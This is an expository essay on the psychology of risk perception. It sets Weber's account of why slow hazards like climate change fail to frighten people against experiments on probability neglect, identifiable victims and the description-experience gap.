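# Experiential and analytic risk processing, and why gradual hazards fail to frighten

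## Two ways of judging a risk

Risk perception is a person's own sense of how dangerous something is, as distinct from an engineer's or epidemiologist's estimate. Psychologists commonly hold that people form this sense in two ways, through feeling and through reasoning. A driver whose car begins to slide on ice feels fear before reasoning about the danger. A homeowner who reads that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground, raises the risk of lung cancer may believe it but feel little fear.

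The difference matters for gradual hazards, which build up in small steps with no single event that marks their arrival. People seldom feel these harms coming and mostly read about them in other people's measurements and forecasts. Elke Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) used the difference to explain why global warming alarmed many climate scientists but left most of the public fairly calm. Her influential account implies that other slow-growing hazards that people know mainly through statistics will also cause too little alarm, and therefore too little protective action.

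### Feeling and analysis

Affect is the quick feeling of good or bad, including fear and worry, that a thing or thought sets off. In experiential processing, people judge risk quickly and automatically by association and feeling, which they learn mainly from what they have lived through. In analytic processing, they judge it slowly and deliberately, using rules such as probability and expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability). Authors use different terms for this distinction. Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, wrote of experiential and rational systems, while Sloman (1996), in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, wrote of associative and rule-based systems.

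Experiential processing uses concrete images, stories and remembered episodes, along with the feelings that came with them. According to Epstein, when people encounter something that matters to them, they automatically recall similar events and how those events felt, and the recalled feelings push them towards what was pleasant and away from what was not. In Weber's example, someone who gets food poisoning from a meal comes to dislike that food and others that taste or smell like it. The experience can also be second-hand, since Epstein counts good literature as a vicarious source. Analytic processing uses words, numbers and other abstract symbols, takes conscious effort, and requires reasons and evidence to justify a conclusion.

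The two modes also need different training. Weber writes that people are born able to learn by association, though they need real experience to learn from. They have to study probability theory or formal logic, and even then they must notice when a situation calls for it. According to Epstein, an analytic judgment can change as quickly as a person can follow an argument, whereas an experiential one changes only with repetition or an intense event. So a person may quickly come to accept a forecast of serious harm without becoming more afraid.

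The two modes run side by side, so they can produce opposite answers to the same problem. Sloman held that people can suppress the associative answer by following rules, but cannot get rid of it. Epstein points to people who drive great distances to avoid flying and feel safer in the car, although they know that driving is more dangerous. He also recalls a 1991 news report about an airliner that had to turn back because passengers endangered it by running screaming into the aisles at the sight of a harmless mouse.

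Researchers dispute whether the mind contains two systems. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, object that Sloman drew the line between them too loosely. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, finds no solid grounds for placing some responses beyond the reach of fast intuition. The account of gradual hazards can hold despite much of this criticism, because it depends on feeling and calculation responding to different features of a risk, whatever mechanisms underlie them.

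### Risk as feelings

Theories of choice long treated emotion as a by-product. In expected utility theory, the standard model in economics, a person values an option by multiplying each possible outcome's utility, u(x), by its probability, p, and adding the results: EU = Σ p·u(x). Probability and severity count in the same way, so a loss that becomes ten times as likely should weigh ten times as much.

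In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) objected that the model leaves out what people feel while they are choosing. They distinguished anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones. An anticipated emotion is one a person expects to feel later. Someone about to buy shares may expect to regret it if the market crashes, and an economist can count that regret as one more consequence of the choice. The model leaves out anticipatory emotions, which people feel at the time of choosing, such as the dread the same person has while placing the order.

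Under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, the feelings people have when they face a risk can arise directly, without any weighing of consequences, and affect behaviour in their own right. Slovic and Peters (2006) describe a closely related idea, the affect heuristic, in *Risk Perception and Affect*. People who use this heuristic judge how risky something is by how good or bad it feels.

Feelings about a risk differ from its calculated size because they depend heavily on mental pictures. People picture winning the lottery in much the same way whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000,000, so they feel much the same thrill. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear is similarly all-or-none, responding more to the possibility of harm than to its probability. As evidence, they report ratings that Weber and Christopher Hsee collected for a study of risky investments. The prices participants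 would pay varied with the odds of gain and loss, but the worry they expected to feel while waiting for the result varied far less.

Vividness, by contrast, has a large effect. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for flight insurance against death from all possible causes, even though the broader policy also covers terrorism. Nearness in time matters too. Ned Welch, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the day came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. In a second run, some students first watched two minutes of *The Shining*, a horror film. Only 6% of them agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of those who had not seen the clip. The groups were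 small and the risk was trivial, but neither the passing of a week nor the film clip gave anyone new information about the risk of telling a joke.

Loewenstein and colleagues say that feeling often drives behaviour when it disagrees with analysis. Phobias are the clearest case, because sufferers commonly know that there is little to fear. To study a more ordinary situation, they asked 115 students to imagine riding in a taxi with a drunk driver, with five miles left to go and no other transport. On scales from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and that of an average student at 3.16. They also rated themselves more likely to get out and walk (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a larger gap in worry tended to see a larger gap in how likely they were to get out (a correlation of 0.58). This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove much, because the taxi was imaginary and students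 who intended to get out might have inferred their worry from that intention.

Five years later, Weber strengthened the earlier paper's claim that feelings "often" drive behaviour, writing that the affective system "usually prevails" when it disagrees with the analytic system. Much of the argument about gradual hazards depends on how far this stronger claim is true.

### Why slow harms should fail to alarm

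One of the three claims behind Weber's explanation for the public's calm is that affect, especially negative affect, drives protective action. Fear and worry signal that something needs doing and motivate people to do it. Some of her evidence is only suggestive. For instance, women report more worry than men about financial risks, and they also join voluntary pension plans in greater numbers and pay more into them.

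Loewenstein and colleagues describe a more direct test, a card game that Antonio Damasio's research group ran in the 1990s. Players could draw from two decks with high payouts and occasional very large losses, or from two safer decks that paid less. After some practice, healthy players' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose just before they drew from a risky deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such rise. They returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the brain damage may have had other effects, and that the patients would have done better than healthy players if the risky decks had paid best overall. Fear can also lead to worse choices. When visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer, the most frightening film reduced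 smoking the most but left viewers less willing to have an X-ray.

Weber also claims that personal experience raises concern more effectively than statistics do. Her illustration is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up learn that up to 1 child in 1,000 will run a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 will have a seizure, and some of them then refuse it. Doctors know the same figures, but they also remember thousands of injections after which nothing happened, and they tend to be strong advocates of the vaccine. (They also have public health to think of, as Weber notes.)

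This is an odd example for her purpose, because the statistics caused the alarm and experience removed it. It makes more sense beside her card-deck experiments, in which people who learned the odds by drawing cards generally gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds. Experience can strongly raise or lower alarm, but it mostly lowers alarm about rare or slow harms because people notice nothing wrong on most days.

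Weber also claims that people's sense of risk matches objective measures poorly. Reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use a scientific name for the illness. The psychologist Paul Slovic analyzed people's ratings of 81 hazards and found that the ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, dread (catastrophic potential and lack of control) and unknown risk (how new or hard to detect a hazard is). Nuclear accidents score high on dread. Weber argues that people who picture global warming as a slow change in temperature would find it familiar and controllable, since they could always "move from Miami to Vancouver".

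A gradual hazard gives most people few bad experiences to learn from, or none that they can recognise, so experiential processing sets off no alarm. They are left with a statistical description, which is less effective at creating concern. The description also usually refers to a distant time. People think abstractly about coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years but concretely about a hurricane due tomorrow, and the emotion comes from the concrete picture. Meanwhile, the costs of prevention are immediate and easy to imagine. If fear is what moves people to protect themselves, these claims together predict that they will do too little about gradual hazards, even when they accept the analysis.

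Weber expected this calm even among farmers and fishermen, who depend on the weather for their living but might still learn too little from each year's experience. She expected climate scientists to be an exception, because they see the changes in the Arctic at first hand and trust statistical models more than most people do. She did not think the calm would last. Her article is subtitled "Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)", and she expected people to become alarmed eventually, perhaps too late, as they gathered more personal evidence. She did not recommend simply frightening people in the meantime, because worrying more about one risk might leave them less worried about others (the finite pool of worry) and because people often stop after one protective step (single-action bias).

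This prediction assumes that people don't feel slow change, that experiencing the harm would change this, and that people who feel alarm then act on it. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

### Attention, worry, concern, priority and urgency

Weber cited a 2001 Gallup report, "Only One in Four Americans are Anxious about the Environment", to show that the public was less concerned than climate scientists. But a poll answer is different from a feeling of fear, and the evidence on gradual hazards is hard to interpret without distinguishing the two.

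*Attention* means having a risk in mind. *Worry* is the unease people feel when they think about it. *Stated concern is* their answer when a survey asks whether the risk worries them. *Issue priority* is where they rank it among other problems, and *felt urgency* is the feeling that it calls for action now. One person may follow every story about melting ice out of curiosity, without worrying. Another may tell a pollster that sea levels worry her very much, but rank hospitals and prices above them and see no reason to act this year.

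Survey researchers have often blurred these differences. In *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 315 questionnaires from around the world. They separated questions about following or discussing climate news, which come close to measuring attention, from questions about threat and worry, and they treated the salience of climate change relative to other issues as a further measure. They warn that findings may look contradictory simply because the questions differed.

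People can also believe in a risk without worrying much about it. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020), in *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry*, analysed interviews with 44,387 people in Israel and 22 European countries from 2016 and 2017. The interviewers asked "How worried are you about climate change?" and offered five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The average was almost exactly the middle answer, "somewhat worried". Belief that humans cause climate change predicted worry better than anything else in the analysis, but its correlation with worry was only 0.30. The correlation between expecting bad effects and worry was 0.29. Single survey questions are noisy, which lowers such correlations. Still, many people evidently held these beliefs without being very worried, as one would expect from the two-mode account. The link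 between belief and worry was weaker on the political right than on the left.

Van der Linden (2017) points out in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern* that climate change is also difficult to experience directly, which makes the choice of measure more important. Gregersen and colleagues credit him with a "hierarchy of concern" that separates personal worry from generalised concern and from judgments of severity and likelihood. On this view, anyone who wants to predict behaviour or policy support should measure personal worry.

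The feeling in Weber's account is fear strong enough to make someone act, and felt urgency is the closest of the five to that. High stated concern about a slow harm therefore does not refute her account, and low stated concern only partly supports it. But if her supporters could dismiss every worried poll answer as not really felt, no survey could count against the account. Testing it requires an independent sign of urgency, such as what people do, pay or give up. A ranking of issues is a poor substitute because, as Kenny and colleagues note, such answers may be "costless": a person can name climate change as the country's biggest problem and still choose cheaper fuel when the two goals conflict.

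## How far feelings override numbers: the electric-shock and named-victim experiments

Weber's claim that feeling usually prevails needs evidence from choices where feeling and calculation conflict. Writers on risk often cite two experiments. In one, people would pay almost as much to avoid a remote chance of an electric shock as to avoid a near-certain one. In the other, people gave more to one hungry girl than to millions of hungry children. Later work supports a weaker version of the first result. Other researchers did not find the second result when they repeated the experiment with a much larger sample, although their participants gave imaginary money.

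### The price of a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to name the most they would pay to stay out of it. Other participants imagined a chance of losing $20 instead. Some heard that the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) reports the median prices:

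| Outcome to avoid | Price at 1% | Price at 99% | Ratio of the two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.43 |

The ratio of the two prices matters more than the prices themselves, because nobody knows what a shock is really worth. Suppose a person's price is w(p) × v, where v is how bad the outcome seems and w(p) is the weight the person gives to its probability, p. Dividing the price at 99% by the price at 1% cancels v and leaves w(0.99)/w(0.01). This ratio is 99 for someone who weighs outcomes strictly by their probability and 1 for someone who ignores probability.

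Neither group's offers rose anywhere near 99-fold as the chance of the bad outcome rose from 1% to 99%. A 1% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of 20 cents, so even the money group offered five times the expected loss to avoid it. But the shock group's offers varied much less with probability. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about ten cents, yet the median offer was $7. This is roughly what Loewenstein and colleagues would expect if fear responds mainly to the possibility of harm.

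Each person in the study heard only one probability, which is an obvious weakness because a 1% chance is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. Sunstein describes insurance studies in which people were willing to pay the same premium on average for risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, and he accepts that people can be insensitive to small probabilities even when they feel little emotion. But this difficulty can't fully explain the result, because the people pricing the $20 loss also heard only one probability and their prices still rose eighteenfold.

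Rottenstreich and Hsee explained the difference by amending prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of risky choice. In that theory, people react strongly when a probability rises from zero or from near certainty to certainty, and much less to changes in between. They proposed that this pattern is more extreme for "affect-rich" outcomes, those that arouse strong feeling. They also found it with prizes, where people preferred an affect-poor prize when they were sure to get it but an affect-rich one when the chance was low.

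Sunstein drew a stronger conclusion, arguing that strong emotion stops people from thinking about likelihood, which he called probability neglect. He asked 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, students offered an average of 2.7 times as much to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 as a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 ($194 against $71). With a gruesome description of the cancer, they offered only 1.8 times as much ($241 against $133). The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reported a clearer result from Harvard, though the groups there were also small. The ratio was about 4 with the plain description and 1.2 with the gruesome one. Almost all of the effect came from the smaller risk, for which the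 average offer rose from $59 to $211 when the description became gruesome.

Sunstein also describes an experiment closer to the problem of gradual hazards, in which Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radon with reactions to radiation from nuclear waste. When the risks were identical, people saw a much greater threat in the waste and were much readier to act against it. The difference in outrage had nearly as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, the effect of outrage shrank, but was still about as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference. Some of this may be reasonable, since people can fairly object more to a danger that somebody else imposes on them. But the experiment does show people paying less attention to an inconspicuous household hazard than its risk would justify.

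The shock study is mostly evidence of overreaction. People pricing a $20 loss followed the odds far better than those pricing the shock, so the study doesn't show that people ignore numbers about harms that leave them calm. A slow harm that arouses little feeling could still get a sensible response from people who know the odds and care about the outcome. But the price people put on avoiding the shock barely changed between a 1% and a 99% chance, which suggests that people already alarmed by a harm will hardly become more alarmed as it gets steadily more likely.

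### Strong feeling or awkward arithmetic?

Besides arousing different feelings, a shock and a $20 loss differ in how easily they can be combined with a probability. Anyone can work out 1% of $20, but there is no obvious way to take 1% of a shock. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argued in *Valuing Money and Things* that this makes gambles over non-monetary things hard to evaluate. On this explanation, people neglect probability even when they are calm, because they don't know what to do with it. In one of their experiments, people who priced a consumer item before valuing a gamble to win it were as sensitive to the odds as people valuing a gamble for money. But consumer items arouse little feeling, so the experiment didn't show whether the same would hold for something more unpleasant.

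For *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked 40 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of lotteries in which their own prices replaced the side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. One drug carries a 15% chance of fever, an expected loss of 3 francs, and the other a 10% chance of insomnia, an expected loss of 2.50 francs. A student who multiplies price by probability will choose the drug that risks insomnia. A student who follows the minimax rule, which compares only the worst outcome of each option and ignores its probability, will choose the drug that risks fever, because fever is the less bad outcome.

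If the side effects and the prices were equivalent, the students should have chosen the same way both times, but they reversed their choices 46% of the time. Random choice would produce about as many reversals, so their pattern matters more than their number. Pachur and colleagues sorted the students by the rule that best fitted their choices. Expected value fitted 60% of the students when they chose about money but only 30% when they chose about side effects, while the share fitted by minimax rose from 5% to 45%. The share fitted by neither rule was no higher for side effects, which counts against the students simply having chosen more carelessly. The students also said the side effects would upset them more than paying the matching sums.

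A second study of 80 students used pleasant outcomes, such as a sea view or a sauna at a hotel, and found a similar but smaller shift. In a third, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. When choosing between money lotteries, they opened both kinds of box about equally often. When choosing between drugs, they looked at outcomes 4.46 times per problem and at probabilities 4.00 times. The difference is reliable, but the students still checked probabilities about 90% as often as outcomes, so they were not ignoring them altogether. Some may have looked at the probabilities but given them little weight.

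Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, directly tested whether the difficulty of calculating with outcomes that have no price explains the effect. They showed half of the participants the price they had personally put on each side effect, for example "fever (15 Sfr)". If the missing number had been the cause, supplying it should have made these choices more like the choices about money, but it made no detectable difference. They also compared outcomes of the same kind. Large money losses upset people more than small ones, and choices between the more upsetting losses were less sensitive to probability, although every outcome was a number. The same was true, more weakly, of the side effects. The difficulty of pricing a shock may well have contributed to the original result, but it does not explain these findings.

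Suter and colleagues gave each of their 82 participants 44 choices of each kind, enough to estimate how each person weighted probabilities. They used a standard formula:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ is sensitivity to probability, and a lower γ makes the curve flatter in the middle. A higher δ gives more weight to the bad outcome at every probability. Among participants who saw no prices beside the side effects, γ averaged 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, while δ averaged 1.72 for money and 5.58 for side effects. With these averages, the formula gives a 99% chance of losing money about six times the weight of a 1% chance, but for side effects the ratio is only 1.8. These ratios are rough because people varied a great deal, but 1.8 is not far from the 1.43 in the shock study.

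Participants differed more than the averages show. The weighting formula best described 95% of them when they chose between money losses. When the same people chose between side effects, it best described 29%, minimax best described 31%, and neither fitted the remaining 40%. Strong feeling therefore seems to make some people ignore probability, while others still weigh it. This is good evidence that feeling weakens the influence of numbers, but "usually prevails" is too strong. All the choices were also hypothetical, and the feelings came from reading the word "insomnia" on a screen, so people who are actually frightened might behave differently.

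### One hungry girl and three million hungry children

The named-victim experiments test whether people respond more to a person they can picture than to a number. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid participants five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated questionnaire and then gave them a charity appeal. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about hunger in several African countries, including a food shortage affecting more than 3 million children in Malawi. All participants could donate any part of the $5 to Save the Children.

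People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Researchers first told some participants that people tend to give more to identified victims. This nearly closed the gap by cutting the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts for the millions described in the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In another of the experiments, people gave $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 when the appeal contained both, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of her story.

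The two appeals differed in more than the presence of a name. One described a single child whom a few dollars might help, and the other described disasters in several countries, where a few dollars might seem pointless. A reader could prefer the first appeal simply by reasoning about what a small gift can do. If adding statistics to a good story dependably weakened it, that would be awkward for anyone who tries to raise alarm with statistics.

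The size of the effect is also in doubt. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, pooled the experiments on it and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and people's willingness to help. Squaring that figure shows that identification accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was clearer in a narrow set of cases, typically with a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for being in need.

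Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the literature on this effect and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. They also repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference between what people would give in response to Rokia's story and in response to the statistics. One significant difference from the original is that participants said what they would give instead of handing over cash. People may be more generous with hypothetical money, and less moved by an appeal that will cost them nothing. But this concern applies equally to the shock study, in which both the shock and the payment were imaginary.

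The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that statistics fail to move people. We can no longer safely assume that a named person will move people more than a number will. There is better evidence that probabilities lose some of their influence when an outcome arouses strong feeling, and that people can respond very differently to two risks of the same size. Statistics may still move people, since participants in the 2007 experiments who saw only numbers gave away over a fifth of their money. Charity is also a poor model of danger in one respect, because the donors felt sympathy for somebody else and had no reason to be afraid for themselves.

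### Does the account need two systems?

Psychologists often explain results like these by saying that a fast, emotional system has overridden a slow, logical one. They usually also describe the first as automatic, unconscious and effortless, and the second as controlled, conscious and effortful. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, Keren and Schul (2009) objected that these features need not occur together. Five either-or features allow 32 combinations, and proponents of a two-system theory have to explain why the mind uses only two of them. Keren and Schul found little evidence that the mind is limited in this way.

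Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) raised the same objection in *The Mythical Number Two*, arguing that researchers had rarely tested whether the features assigned to each system occur together, and that in known cases they do not. An experienced driver, for instance, steers on purpose, which fits the second system, but with almost no effort, which fits the first. Fear has mixed features as well. It may arise without any intention, but a person can also become frightened by deliberately thinking through what a diagnosis would mean.

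Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already conceded much of this in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They gave up the long lists of features and wrote of two types of processing, because the word "system" suggests two distinct machines in the brain. Type 1 processing runs automatically once triggered and uses little working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Type 2 processing needs working memory and lets people suppose things they don't believe. Other features, such as speed or emotion, often accompany one type but don't define it, so Type 2 processing can produce a quick answer and Type 1 processing a correct one.

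This reply answers the objection about bundles of features, but it also removes emotion from the definition of both types. Evidence for Type 1 and Type 2 processing therefore no longer automatically supports Weber's account of a feeling system and a calculating system. In a 2022 criticism that moves further from the old picture, De Neys suggests that people often have several intuitions at once, including sound logical ones that practice has made automatic. They start to deliberate when competing intuitions are about equally strong, and stop when one is clearly stronger. On this view, a conflict between fear and the odds could be a conflict between two intuitions.

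Suter and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of a two-system model on choices of this kind. The model, which Mukherjee proposed in 2010, adds two valuations of a gamble. One uses the outcomes but ignores their probabilities, and the other is a scaled expected value. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much the first counts. As the theory predicts, this number was higher for side effects (0.44) than for money (0.20). But the model described people's choices no better than the weighting formula and minimax did, and it failed to explain the choices of just as many people. The results are therefore compatible with two systems but are not particular evidence for them.

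Most of Weber's account doesn't require separate experiential and analytic systems. It requires that fear and calculation respond to different features of a risk, and that fear affects what people do beyond the effect of their estimates of probability and loss. A single system that attends more to vivid outcomes than to percentages would meet both conditions. It would produce both the weaker response to radon and the small change in what people would pay to avoid a shock as its probability rises.

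Two of Weber's stronger claims do depend on the two systems being separate. One is that the affective system usually prevails when the two disagree. Researchers can test a more modest version, that people's worry predicts their behaviour better than their stated odds do when the two conflict, without settling how the mind is built. The other claim is that the two systems learn from different things, so that statistics inform the analytic one without much affecting the experiential one. If De Neys is right that practice can turn reasoning into intuition, someone who works with a set of figures for long enough might come to find them frightening. This may have happened to Weber's climate scientists, who were alarmed partly because they trusted their models.

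## Learning a risk by experience or from statistics: the card-deck experiments

Weber holds that people learn about danger better from what happens to them than from figures. If so, two people who face the same odds may judge them differently because one has experienced the risk and the other has only read the figures. Psychologists have tested this with simple gambles for money. In a decision from description, a person reads the possible outcomes and their probabilities before choosing. In a decision from experience, a person is told neither, and learns which outcomes occur and how often by seeing them one at a time. The description-experience gap is the difference between the choices people make in these two ways when the odds are the same.

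People respond differently to a risk when they learn the odds by experience than when they read them, and the difference can be large when one of the outcomes is rare. People who read the odds of a rare loss were more cautious about it than people who learned the odds by experience. This finding fits poorly with Weber's explanation of public calm about global warming.

### Two decks of cards

Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004), in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*, set out to compare people with foraging birds and insects, which can learn the odds of finding food only by looking for it. Earlier research on people was little help, because experimenters had described the odds in all 226 choices between a sure thing and a gamble that Weber and her colleagues found.

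In the first experiment, 110 students in Ohio chose between two decks of 50 cards. Every card in one deck showed the same sum of money. Some cards in the other deck showed a larger sum and the rest showed zero, and the two decks paid the same on average. The students turned over cards from either deck, putting each one back, until they felt they knew which deck they preferred. This took about 20 cards. They then drew one card from their chosen deck for a real payoff. Each student did this with five pairs of decks. In a second experiment, 55 other students chose between the same decks after seeing the odds in pie charts.

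In one pair, the first deck always paid $9 and the second paid $10 on 90% of its cards. Only 24% of the students who had sampled the cards chose the sure $9, compared with 72% of those who had seen the odds. The rare outcome was a blank card, and it put off the students who had seen the odds much more than those who had sampled. When the choice was between a sure $1 and a 10% chance of $10, the rare outcome was a win and the preferences reversed. The sure $1 was chosen by 68% of the students who had sampled, but only 40% of those who had seen the odds.

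Rarity doesn't fully explain these results. When the choice was between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2, 58% of the samplers and 24% of the readers took the sure dollar, although neither outcome of the gamble was rare. The experiments also included no losses. The worst outcome was winning nothing, which is milder than a real danger.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) added problems in which students could lose points. They divided 100 students in Haifa into a group that read the odds and a group that learned them by clicking on two unmarked buttons as often as they liked. Each student faced three of six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. Each point was worth two cents.

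| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
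| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the rare outcome had less influence on the samplers than on the readers. The difference averaged 36 percentage points, and only the second row's was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The 10% chance of losing 32 is the closest of the six to a real hazard. That gamble's average loss was slightly larger than the sure loss (3.2 points against 3), yet twice as many samplers as readers took it.

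The readers' behavior fits prospect theory, in which people give small stated probabilities more weight than they deserve. Weber suggests that attention may explain this. Someone looking at a pie chart probably spends about as long on the thin slice as on the thick one, which brings the weights of the two outcomes closer together.

### Samples that miss the rare outcome

Impatience alone can explain part of the samplers' behaviour. They stopped after a median of 15 clicks, or around seven per button. If a button loses 32 points one time in ten, the chance of clicking it seven times without seeing the loss is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Someone who never sees the loss will naturally choose that button over one that always loses 3 points.

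Small samples can also mislead people who do see the rare outcome. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source that produces an event 10% of the time. On average, they would see the event twice. But 392 of them would see it once or not at all, 285 would see it exactly twice, and 323 would see it more often, so more people would see too few events than too many. In the actual experiment, 78% of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied.

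These accidents of sampling strongly affected what people chose. In the rare-loss problem, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the 13 (46%) who saw it at least as often as expected did. That is not far from the 36% of readers who took it, and with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

The results of the $9 problem suggest that something besides sampling error also affected people's choices. Weber, Shafir and Blais calculate that about 35% of people would see no blanks in ten draws from the $10 deck. Even if all of those people chose that deck, 63% of the others would have had to choose it too to produce the observed total of 76%, whereas only 28% of the readers chose it. Some of the others will have seen just one blank in a long run of draws, so sampling error could explain more of the difference than this calculation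 allows, but probably not all of it.

### A rule for learning from experience

Weber's explanation gives most of the credit to recency, the tendency for recent events to count for more than older ones. On her account, people who learn from experience keep a running impression of each option and revise it after every outcome. The simplest rule of this kind is:

V becomes V + a(x − V)

Here V is how good or bad the option currently seems, x is the latest outcome, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the person learns. After each outcome, the person moves V toward x by a fraction a of the difference between them.

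Take a hazard that causes a loss of 10 in one round out of ten and no loss in the others. The average loss is 1 per round, so an accurate impression would be V = −1. Suppose a person starts with exactly that impression, learns at a rate of a = 0.3, and immediately suffers a loss:

| Round | Outcome, x | V before | Change, 0.3 × (x − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −1.00 | −2.70 | −3.70 |
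| 2 | 0 | −3.70 | +1.11 | −2.59 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.59 | +0.78 | −1.81 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.81 | +0.54 | −1.27 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.27 | +0.38 | −0.89 |

The loss makes the hazard seem nearly four times as bad as it is. After four quiet rounds it seems slightly milder than it is, and it continues to seem so until the next loss. Losses come ten rounds apart on average. After nine quiet rounds V has risen to about −0.15, so the person feels roughly a seventh of the true risk just before the next loss.

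Over a long period, V still averages −1, so the rule doesn't make people underrate rare losses on average. But V is too mild in nearly two-thirds of rounds, always by less than 1, and too severe in the rest, sometimes by several times the true value. If many people faced this hazard and had their losses at different times, most would feel too safe at any given moment, while a minority who had recently been hit would feel far too threatened. Weber likewise expects people's choices from experience to be more volatile than those from description.

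Unlike sampling error, the effect of recency does not shrink with more experience. If a person replaces a with 1/n in the nth round, V becomes the plain average of every outcome so far, and sampling error shrinks with more rounds. With a fixed at 0.3, the last five rounds always carry 83% of the weight in V, so someone who has seen a thousand rounds is hardly better informed than someone who has seen twenty.

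Weber and colleagues fitted a related rule to their card data, in which each payoff changes a person's tendency to choose a deck, not their estimate of its worth. It did poorly on the $9 problem, predicting that 51% of students would take the sure sum when only 24% did. The prediction fell to 34% once they assumed that people who had seen no blanks would always take the $10 deck, so even in their own model, sampling error explained much of the result.

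### How large the gap is, and what causes it

The early experiments were small, and researchers soon disagreed about what they showed. As Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could account for the discrepancy. Barron and Ursino replied that people underweight rare events more than sampling error alone would explain.

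Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled 80 sets of original data, covering more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. People who learned from experience sampled the outcomes at no charge before making one choice that counted. In most sets they decided when to stop sampling, but in 21 the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Choices from description and experience differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points when the researchers counted how often people chose as if rare events mattered less, and by 13.4 points when they compared people's choices with the predictions of prospect theory.

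The average gap differed greatly between kinds of problem. When people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, it was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, it was only about 7.5 points, partly because both could contain rare outcomes whose effects cancelled out. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, a later review by two of the same researchers, Hertwig and Wulff, gives similar figures of 18.7 and 7 points. Paying now to avoid a possible disaster resembles the choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so the larger figure is probably more relevant to protective action. It is still much smaller than the 48-point difference in the $9 problem.

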